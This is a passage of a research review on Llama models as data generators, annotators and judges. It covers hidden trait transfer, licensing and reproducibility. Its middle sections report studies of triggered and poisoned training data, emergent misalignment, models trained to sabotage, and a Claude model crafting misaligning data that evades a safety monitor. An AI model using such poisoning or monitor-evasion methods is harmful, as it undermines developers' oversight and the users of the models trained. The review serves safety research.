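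The results differ when the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal is less hidden in this setup because the teacher assigns a probability to "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When the team left animal names out of the training for one pair of models of different sizes, almost none of the preference passed.

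Using a different model family is also not a reliable barrier when the data is ordinary prose. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack worked regardless of which model wrote the data and survived 11 data-level defences, including paraphrasing every example. Feng and colleagues cite later work that found faint traces of the preference in this text, which people and model judges could often identify. If so, transfer between families may depend on meaning that the filters missed rather than on shared weights.

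### Skills and triggered behaviour

Subliminal learning would be more worrying if it could pass on traits less harmless than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026), by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, tested more complicated traits, mostly with a teacher and student built from the same Qwen model.

| Trait | Data | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% |
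| Cheating in a chess game | Number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% |

In a third experiment, the teacher answered in French only if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained on number lists, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the prompt had a man's name or no name. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family picked up no trait from the letter-counting data, which is the most like a real instruction dataset.

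Dubiński and colleagues call their tasks somewhat artificial and don't claim that the same thing happens in commercial training. The chess result and the main French result relied on the teacher's token probabilities. Producing the French behaviour from sampled numbers alone took 50 times as much data.

### Which Llama pipelines meet the condition

The last column below is an inference from these experiments. None of them tested the datasets in the table.

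| Pipeline | Teacher | Student | Shared starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Yes |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | No |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Base | No |
| Magpie-Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | SmolLM2 1.7B | No, and a different family |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Models cut down from Llama 3.1 8B | Partly, with the 8B teacher |

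Magpie-Air is the clearest case, because Meta made the teacher, the 8B instruct model, by further training the student, the 8B base model. The two differ only in Meta's post-training, so the data could pass on the effects of that training, including habits that no single example shows. This transfer might even be useful, and could partly explain why the student did worse with Qwen's answers than with Llama's.

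The theory fits only loosely, since Meta's post-training was far more than one small step. In addition, most of the experiments used a system prompt to give the teacher its trait. When Blank and colleagues instead fine-tuned a teacher to prefer cats, the effect was weaker, and the student named cats in 19.2% of its answers.

For the 70B and 405B teachers, the Qwen results suggest little or no hidden transfer to an 8B student. The small Llama 3.2 models are harder to judge because they trained on token probabilities, which passed preferences between different models in Tang's experiments.

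An annotator may be able to transmit a preference without writing any text. Feng and colleagues had an OLMo 2 1B model with a preference for owls score response pairs in existing preference datasets. Another copy of OLMo 2 1B, trained on the highest-scoring pairs, mentioned owls more often in its stories. A Llama 3 8B model that chooses the training data for another 8B model could have a similar influence, though nobody in these studies tested this with Llama.

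### Narrow bad data, broad bad behaviour

Models can also learn harmful behavior from training examples that are visibly flawed. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes, and the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, which suggests that the model was learning something about the intent behind the code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

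Open-weight models are susceptible too. Nief and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues that found emergent misalignment across several model families and sizes. Anyone generating code with a Llama model therefore has a reason to remove unsafe programs, even if keeping them doesn't lower the student's coding scores. NVIDIA's finding that students tolerate many wrong maths solutions doesn't show that unsafe code is harmless, because NVIDIA measured only accuracy on maths.

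Checking each dataset separately may miss poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that did little on its own but became effective after the researchers added clean data of the same kind. In one experiment, Qwen3 8B trained on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model told to answer in German, and it never used German itself. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained a particular cue, and never without the cue.

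Clarke and colleagues propose that clean examples without the cue provide a contrast that links the trait to the cue. If every example contains the cue, nothing in the data links the trait to the cue rather than to the task. In a similar experiment, examples of cheating on a grading criterion raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under the prompt used with those examples, but left it unchanged under an ordinary prompt.

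Screening can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models.

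### Evidence from released datasets

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the trait and planted it, often in every example of the poisoned data. The results show that traits can pass through generated data, but they give little evidence of how often this happens by accident.

Two studies looked at datasets that people use in practice. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used language models to predict which rows of UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, would cause misalignment. Models trained without those rows showed less misalignment on a multiple-choice test of 15 kinds of failure than models trained on the unfiltered data. UltraChat had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, so ordinary moderation had missed those rows. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examined all 939,343 examples in a post-training dataset and reports that the ones that weaken a model's safety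 often look harmless. It found them by computing how each example would change the model, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Neither result shows that a teacher passed on a hidden trait or that the resulting models harmed their users. The best-documented safety loss from a Llama-written dataset is still the drop in refusals after training on Magpie-Pro, and that drop probably has an ordinary cause.

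### What a downloader can check

A person who downloads a teacher model can confirm that the file is the one its publisher posted, usually by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file does. A match with the publisher's checksum rules out damage or tampering along the way, but it doesn't show that the publisher's own file is harmless.

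Researchers often use copies of Llama that a third party has re-uploaded, compressed or fine-tuned, and these are harder to check than Meta's originals. Van der Weijden and colleagues took their Llama judge from the page of Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. An exact copy has the same checksum as Meta's file, but a quantized copy doesn't, because quantization changes the weights. It is safer to download the original and quantize it oneself. Comparing a copy's answers with the original's can reveal a crude alteration, but only if it shows up on the prompts tested.

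Behaviour that depends on a trigger is the hardest to find. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers it, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including one. The French-speaking students would have passed any test whose questions contained no women's names. This problem also applies to Meta's original files, since outsiders can't inspect the tuning data, although none of these studies reports a hidden trait in them.

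### Choosing a defence

Using a teacher from another family, or at least another size, is the simplest precaution against transfer through shared weights. It worked in the number experiments on Qwen and in the letter-counting test. It doesn't protect against faults in the meaning of the text, and a student may learn less from an unfamiliar teacher. The precaution may not be worthwhile if the original teacher is harmless and its origin is known. It makes more sense if the only available 8B teacher is an altered copy from an unknown source.

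Testing the trained student covers more kinds of harm, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the student acquired a trait. Given Clarke's results, the test should use the final mixture of data. It should also use the same system prompt as the training, and include everyday requests, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal when they wrote about something else.

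Researchers can see which habits are new by comparing the student with a control student trained on another teacher's data. Detecting small changes takes many answers, such as about 1,100 from each student for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

More thorough audits can catch open misbehaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result doesn't extend to concealed behaviour.

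Records of which model wrote each example help developers trace a problem, though they don't prevent it. If a student model shows an unexpected trait, its developers can retrain it without one teacher's data and see whether the trait disappears. "Llama 3 8B" is too vague a record. It should give the release, the checksum of the model file and the system prompt. The system prompt is needed because in most of the number experiments it was the source of the trait, and the teacher's weights were unaltered.

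## Preference leakage: models graded by their relatives

Records of which model wrote a student model's training data also help in choosing a judge. Suppose a team trains one student on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and another on answers from GPT-4o, then has Llama 3.3 70B compare the two. The first student has learned to write somewhat like Llama, so it may win because of that resemblance rather than the quality of its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and ran the main experiments on it in *Preference Leakage*.

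In preference leakage, a judge overrates text written by a student model that is linked to it through the student's training data. This differs from self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own text. It also differs from test questions leaking into training data, because it can inflate a score even when the student has never seen anything like the test.

Leakage may account for some of the PiKa student's lead over the Magpie-Pro student, because GPT-4o wrote the PiKa examples and also seems to have judged the results. But a student trained on easier GPT-4o examples did worse than the Magpie-Pro student, so sharing a model with the judge didn't guarantee a good result. Magpie's original tests carry less risk of leakage because GPT-4 judged students trained on Llama's data, although most of the filters were also Llama models.

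### Measuring the effect

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One descends from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT or two sizes of Llama 3.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct each served as both generator and judge. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 requests. The team then trained the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They avoided instruct versions because those might already have learned from another model's output. The judges compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

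Call the two teachers A and B and their students a and b. W(a, B) is the win rate of student a when teacher B is the judge. The preference leakage score is

score = ½ × [ (W(a, A) − M(a)) / M(a) + (W(b, B) − M(b)) / M(b) ]

where M(a) is the average of W(a, A) and W(a, B), and M(b) is the same for student b. Suppose Llama's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when Llama is the judge, but in only 40% when Gemini is. Without ties, Gemini's student then wins 60% with Gemini and 40% with Llama. Both averages are 50%, and each student does 10 points better than that with its own teacher. Since 10 is a fifth of 50, the score is 20%. In an even contest like this one, the score is simply the number of points by which the result moves when the other teacher takes over as judge.

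The score doesn't show which judge is responsible. If Llama were neutral and Gemini favoured its own student by 20 points, the score would be almost the same. The table gives the average over both benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
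| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Llama 3.3 has a high score only when paired with Gemini, which suggests that Gemini caused most of it. A comparison with three human annotators, who chose the better answer for 100 AlpacaEval questions, also supports this. Relative to their majority choices, Gemini favoured its student most, GPT-4o second most and Llama 3.3 least. A win rate based on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so Gemini's first place is more certain than the order of the other two.

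Small differences in the table mean little, because the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7% when the team reworded the judges' prompt.

### What made leakage stronger or weaker

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on Mistral models trained on data generated by GPT-4o and Gemini. Judges generally gave these models higher scores when they were more closely related to the model that had generated the training data.

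| Relationship between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given new requests | 22.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given the same requests | 19.3% |
| Same family, similar version (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

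In the second and third rows, a Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers and then wrote the data for a new Mistral student. The judge's influence was almost as strong after this extra step. The low figure for older versions may partly reflect weaker judges, because a judge that often chooses at random can't consistently favour any model. The team did not test related Llama models, so the 8.9% is only a rough guide to what might happen if Llama 3.1 405B wrote the data and Llama 3.1 70B graded the student.

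When the team replaced part of the 30,000 examples with human-written ones or with output from a range of other models, the leakage score fell roughly in proportion to the share of original examples that remained. They found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

The training method seemed to matter even more. The average score was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% with DPO, and −2.7% when the student saw four of the teacher's examples in its prompt instead of training on them. But the DPO experiment also changed the teacher's task from writing answers to choosing the better of two existing ones, so the lower score may mean that annotators pass on less of their style than generators do, whatever the training method.

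Leakage was weakest on maths questions and stronger on writing and programming, where several answers can be good. It also tended to be higher for the smallest student models than for the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mainly learns the surface features of its training data.

One test of the role of surface features used Qwen3 8B to rewrite the students' answers while keeping the content. Removing stylistic habits lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Much of the effect remained, so either the rewriting left some traces or the judges also responded to the content.

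The judges could not recognise answers from their own students, the models trained on their data. When asked which of two answers came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, compared with 50% by chance. Yet a small BERT classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Asking a judge whether it recognises its student therefore doesn't test for leakage, because the text can contain traces that the judge fails to identify.

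Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. The comparison covers only three closely related models, so the difference could easily have another cause.

### When a high win rate is deserved

A judge may prefer its relatives' answers because they are better. Self-preference research has dealt with this problem for longer, and its methods apply here too. One is to use questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at maths problems where exactly one of two answers was correct. When a 70B Llama 3 model chose its own answer, that answer was correct 95% of the time.

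That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a strong model that is right on 95 of 100 such problems would also score 95% as a judge if it always picked its own answer. Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong are more useful, and Qwen2.5 72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of them. Reasoning before giving a verdict lowered that rate on both maths and factual questions.

Even this may not be favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

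| Test | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Code (MBPP+) | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Each row is based on only 50 to 63 questions, but the excess on MMLU is too large to be due to chance. Across all the models and tests, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared with this control. Researchers could test for preference leakage the same way, by replacing a related student's wrong answers with an unrelated student's.

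Open-ended requests have no known correct answers, so family bias has to be measured by comparing judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families judge one another's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, 12 points above an even 50%. The other three judges gave them 54.4%, so 4.4 of those points probably reflect better answers, and the remaining 7.6 are the family effect.

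Judges from all four families favoured their own family under this method. The bias was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, the lowest of the four. Adding human verdicts as a control for quality did not reduce the overall effect. *Play Favorites* (2025), an earlier study, found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama judges, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Llama judges therefore seem less prone to family bias than most, although the MMLU result shows that they have some.

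Familiarity probably explains much of the family effect. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found that judges overrate text with low perplexity, whether or not they wrote it. In the four-family study, the average token was about twice as probable to a judge when the text came from its own family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A student model trained on the judge's text could benefit in the same way, because the training makes its answers more predictable to the judge. But predictable text may also be clearer, so these results don't prove that familiarity is the cause.

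### Choosing independent judges

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family, but the family name doesn't show whose verdicts the judge was trained on. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts inherit a preference for GPT-4's answers. A Llama model fine-tuned on such verdicts is therefore related to both Llama and GPT-4.

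A panel of judges prevents one family from deciding the result, but it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. If the errors of every two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6, and no number of judges is worth more than five. Measured panels are no better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten open-weight judges at 3.5, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts that of nine judges from seven families at 2.0 to 2.5. Giving less weight to judges that tend to make the same mistakes helps a little. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote for Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*.

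On comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4's rate of errors in favour of its student models was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against them. Li and colleagues found that a prompt warning GPT-4 to be fair did not narrow this gap, which was 18.3 points with the warning. Having it reason first reduced the gap to 15.6. With paraphrasing, the gap was 18.7, although rewriting had worked in their other experiment. The best method estimated the bias from similar examples that had been set aside and corrected for it, which cut the gap to 7.3.

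Leakage may also be weaker with newer models, though the evidence so far is limited. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on up to 3,800 examples of dental coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the small models trained on more of this data. No measure showed that pattern for both models. But even the smallest training set had 1,000 Claude examples, which may have been enough to teach the style, and the study did not include a model trained on another model's writing for comparison.

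A better test uses student models from two teachers and at least three graders. If Llama 3.3 70B rates its own student above GPT-4o's in 60% of comparisons, the other graders' ratings can show whether that student is better or Llama is biased toward it.

| Grader | If the student is better | If the grade is inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, its teacher | 60% | 60% |
| A judge unrelated to either teacher | 59% | 48% |
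| People | 58% | 47% |

The judge models should see every pair in both orders. In the four-family study, Llama 3.1 changed its verdict on 47.3% of pairs when the answer order was reversed, and Gemma 2 did so on 78.8%. The human graders should grade a random sample of the same pairs without knowing which student model wrote which answer. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the win rate they measure is 2.5 points, small enough to distinguish 58% from 47%.

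A team that has these human verdicts can still use the related judge if it applies the correction used above for the newspaper comments, with the judge's verdict in place of the model's label. This removes the family advantage along with any other consistent bias.

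## The Llama licence and which models can still be had

Each Llama 3 release has its own licence, so what a team may do with Llama's labels or text depends on which release produced them. The original licence forbids using the output to improve a language model outside the Llama 3 family. Since Llama 3.1, licensees may train any model on the output, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

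### What changed between April and July 2024

Meta still displays the original licence on the Hugging Face page for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The licence forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 3 itself and models derived from it. Xu and colleagues could therefore train Llama 3 8B Base on Magpie's conversations, but not a Qwen model.

For Llama 3.1, Meta deleted this clause and widened an existing naming rule. In April the rule had covered models that developers made using Llama 3 itself, and in July Meta added models made using Llama's output. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, who compared the two texts line by line in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, points out that Meta also narrowed its branding rule. Any product that used Llama 3 had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", while the later rule applies only to products that contain Llama.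 Meta kept the new naming rule in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement*.

In an example from Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a synthetic dataset, pretrains a new model on it and releases the model. The new model's name must begin with "Llama", but the model doesn't need the "Built with Llama" label because it may contain no part of Llama.

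By that example, the instruct version of SmolLM2 should have "Llama" at the start of its name, since the 405B model wrote 39% of its tuning examples. Hugging Face may have had separate permission. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron models do follow the rule. Compliance with the branding rule seems to be rare, since almost nobody displays the "Built with" label, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

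Each later licence covers only its own release, so the terms for earlier output did not change. Meta's FAQ still lists the restriction for Llama 2 and the original Llama 3. The scores behind FineWeb-Edu and the conversations in Magpie-Air and Magpie-Pro all came from the original Llama 3, so the April terms still apply to them. Willison welcomed Meta's decision to drop the restriction in July 2024, but wrote that researchers had mostly been ignoring it anyway.

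### Very large companies, forbidden uses and the EU

A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. For Llama 3.1, that month was June 2024, so a company that first passed 700 million in 2025 can still use the model without asking. The clause affects a few very large technology companies and no universities, but it applies to a researcher who accepts the licence on behalf of one of those companies.

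Every licence also includes an acceptable use policy. Most of its bans concern obvious abuses such as fraud and terrorism, but three of them can affect ordinary research with annotators and generators:

- Users may not infer health, demographic or other sensitive information about individuals without the rights and consents that the law requires. A project that labels named social media users by their likely illnesses could break this rule.
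- Users may not present Llama's output as the work of people, so a dataset's description has to be honest about who labelled it.
- Users may not generate malicious code. The policies for Llama 3 and 3.1 contain no exception for a team that wants samples of malware to train a detector.

Meta invites researchers with a forbidden or doubtful use to write to it, and considers their requests case by case.

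The restriction for the European Union covers only multimodal models. In the Llama 3 family, these are the 11B and 90B versions of Llama 3.2, which can read images. Meta does not license them to individuals who live in the EU or to companies based there. A German university can label web pages with Llama 3.3 70B, but it can't download the 90B model to label photographs. The restriction makes little difference for text work, because the 11B and 90B models use the text parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

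According to Meta's FAQ, the restriction depends on where the company is based rather than where its staff work. An American company may let developers in its Paris office use the 90B model, and may sell the resulting product to European customers. An EU resident who works for that company may use the model at work but not for a private project.

### A dataset, a classifier and a language model

Suppose a team uses a Llama model to score 500,000 web pages and publishes the scores. The team then trains a small classifier on the scores, uses the classifier to select pages from a large crawl, and trains a new language model, Heron, on those pages.

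| What the team distributes | Scores from the original Llama 3 | Scores from Llama 3.1 or later |
|---|---|---|
| The scored pages | Allowed | Allowed, under any name |
| The classifier | Probably allowed by the licence, but not according to Meta's FAQ | Allowed if its name begins with "Llama" |
| Heron | Unclear | Allowed, but unclear whether it has to become "Llama Heron" |

Neither licence restricts publishing a dataset of model output. A team has to attach the licence when it distributes the "Llama Materials", which Meta defines as the model and its documentation, and a file of scores contains neither. It is less certain whether the April ban applies to someone else who downloads only the scores, because the agreement starts when a person accepts it or gets access to the model, and they have done neither.

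Meta's documents are inconsistent about whether the restriction covers a classifier trained on the original Llama 3's scores. The licence mentions only large language models, and it would be a stretch to call FineWeb-Edu's classifier one, since it is an embedding model with 769 trained parameters on top. But Meta's FAQ describes the restriction as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". The licence's narrower wording should count for more, because the licence incorporates the use policy but not the FAQ. A classifier trained on scores from Llama 3.1 or later is clearly an AI model trained on Llama's output, so the naming rule applies.

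Heron is the hardest case because it trains on pages written by people, and Llama's scores are not part of the training text. On a narrow reading of the licence, the team used Llama's output only to train the classifier. On a broad one, using the scores to get a better language model also counts as improving that model. Under the April licence, the broad reading would stop any licensee from training a model outside the Llama 3 family on FineWeb-Edu. Under the licences for later releases, the choice of reading affects only what the model may be called. The Allen Institute for AI sorted pages for Olmo 3 with a classifier trained partly on Llama 3.1's labels, so the name "Olmo 3" complies with the licence only on the narrow reading.

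Hugging Face published Llama's scores and the classifier for anyone to use, while NVIDIA relabelled the same text samples with other models, perhaps partly because of the licence.

A team that wants to avoid the question can relabel a sample with Llama 3.3 70B, but it then has to train a new classifier, choose a new threshold and score the whole crawl again.

### The dispute over "open source"

When Meta released Llama 3.1, it called the 405B model "the first frontier-level open source AI model". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects that description. *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* gives the organisation's three reasons: the licence doesn't let people use the models for whatever purpose they like, discriminates against some users, and restricts fields of activity.

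The 700-million-user clause and the use policy support these objections. But the newer licences' EU restriction covers only the multimodal versions, so the Initiative overstates it when it says they exclude everyone in the EU from using the model.

Meta's best-known reply concerned a different document, the definition of open-source AI that the Initiative published in October 2024. The definition requires developers to give details of their training data. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reports that a Meta spokesperson answered that there is "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't capture the complexity of current models. This is a fair argument about training data, where people disagree about what openness requires, but a weak defence of the licence, since a limit on who may use a product and for what means much the same for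 a model as for a word processor.

Meta's FAQ now addresses whether Llama is open source without using the term in its answer. It describes a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. "Open-weight" is a more accurate description of what researchers get.

### Where to get Llama 3 models in late 2026

Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B on its download page and recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a "high-performance replacement". That is good advice for a new project but not for repeating an old one, because Llama 3.3 has different weights and can give different labels. People who already have Llama 3.1 70B may keep using it, since Meta can end the licence only if they break its terms. They may also pass copies on, so a university could archive the model and supply it to a team repeating a study.

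The original Llama 3 is still available from several places. Hugging Face has the files for the 70B instruct model but requires users to accept the licence and share their contact details. Amazon Web Services (AWS)'s *Llama 3 70B Instruct* still listed the hosted model as active in six regions in September 2026. But AWS had committed to keeping it only until 23 April 2025, so a study that depends on this service could lose access. Featherless also hosts the model, and Meta names Microsoft, Google, IBM, Databricks and Groq among other companies that host Llama models.

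In April 2026, Meta moved on from Llama, announcing Muse Spark, the first model in a new family. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes Muse Spark as proprietary and a clean break from Llama. *Life After Llama* reports that the change worried developers who had built projects on Llama's downloadable weights.

Two open-weight Muse models followed. Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that it is small enough for a computer with one consumer GPU. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no naming rule, user limit or use policy. At 16 bits the model needs about 60 GB of memory, so it fits on one H100, while Llama 3.3 70B needs two. Meta designed it for agents that run on a person's own computer, so a team should test it against human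 labels before using it as an annotator.

The much larger Muse Spark Open came out in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs about twice the memory of Llama 3.1 405B but about a tenth of the computation per token.

The licence for Meta's strongest open-weight model is more restrictive than Llama's in some ways. Lambert explains that a company needs a separate agreement if it deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business. The licence allows internal research, but its conditions also cover the model's output, and Lambert considers it legally unclear whether people can safely train other models on that output. Llama 3.3 70B therefore has clearer terms for generating a public dataset.

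The later maths datasets mostly used teachers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, and there are now many other candidates. By Lambert's count, before October 2026 Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two of them, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. These rankings measure general ability, which has not reliably predicted how much a student learns from a teacher.

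### What fixed weights do and don't guarantee

Someone who repeats a study with a saved copy of the weights can still get different output, because the output also depends on the software, hardware and settings.

One cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Meta released the weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps about eight binary digits of each number, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the real differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

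Software often processes several texts together in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The same comment can then get slightly different probabilities. Changing the GPU or the software version can have the same effect, even at temperature zero.

A difference this small will change a one-token label only if two labels are almost equally likely. Long texts are more likely to change, because one changed token can alter everything after it. If rounding changed one token in 5,000, it would affect 0.02% of one-token labels but 18% of 1,000-token maths solutions (1 − 0.9998^1000 ≈ 0.18). A regenerated dataset will therefore differ somewhat from the original, even with the same weights and prompts.

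Sampling settings can matter far more. Meta's example code for Llama 3 70B Instruct sets the temperature to 0.6 and samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If the model assigns 70% to "hostile" and 30% to "neutral", it will answer "neutral" in about 20% of runs at those settings. A researcher who copies the example code unchanged will get labels that are partly random.

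Quantization changes a model's weights, and a host may offer a quantized model under the original name. Featherless lists *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct* at 8-bit precision, although Meta released it at 16-bit. AWS's page for the same model doesn't give the precision. Two teams that report using "Llama 3 70B Instruct" may therefore have used different weights.

The files that accompany the weights can change too. Protect AI's *meta-llama / Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct* lists the commits (saved changes) to the model's Hugging Face folder, including updates to the configuration of the model and of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tokenizer settings can include the chat template, so an update could change the model's input even if the weights stay the same.

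To make a study repeatable, a paper should record:

- the exact release, size and type of model, such as "Llama 3.1 70B Instruct", with the commit and the checksums of the files
- the numerical precision, and who quantized the model and by what method
- the software and its version, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch size
- the full prompt, including the system prompt, the chat template and the order of the answer options
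- the temperature and other sampling settings, the maximum length of an answer, and the random seed (the number that starts the random choices)
- the rules for handling refusals and invalid answers
- for a hosted model, the company, the model's identifier there, the region and the dates of use
- the version of the licence

The team should also publish the labels or generated text where privacy and copyright allow. Others can then repeat the analysis on the same data without running the model, or rerun the model and count how many labels change.

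An exact repeat will also reproduce the model's mistakes, such as the false difference between the two newspapers.
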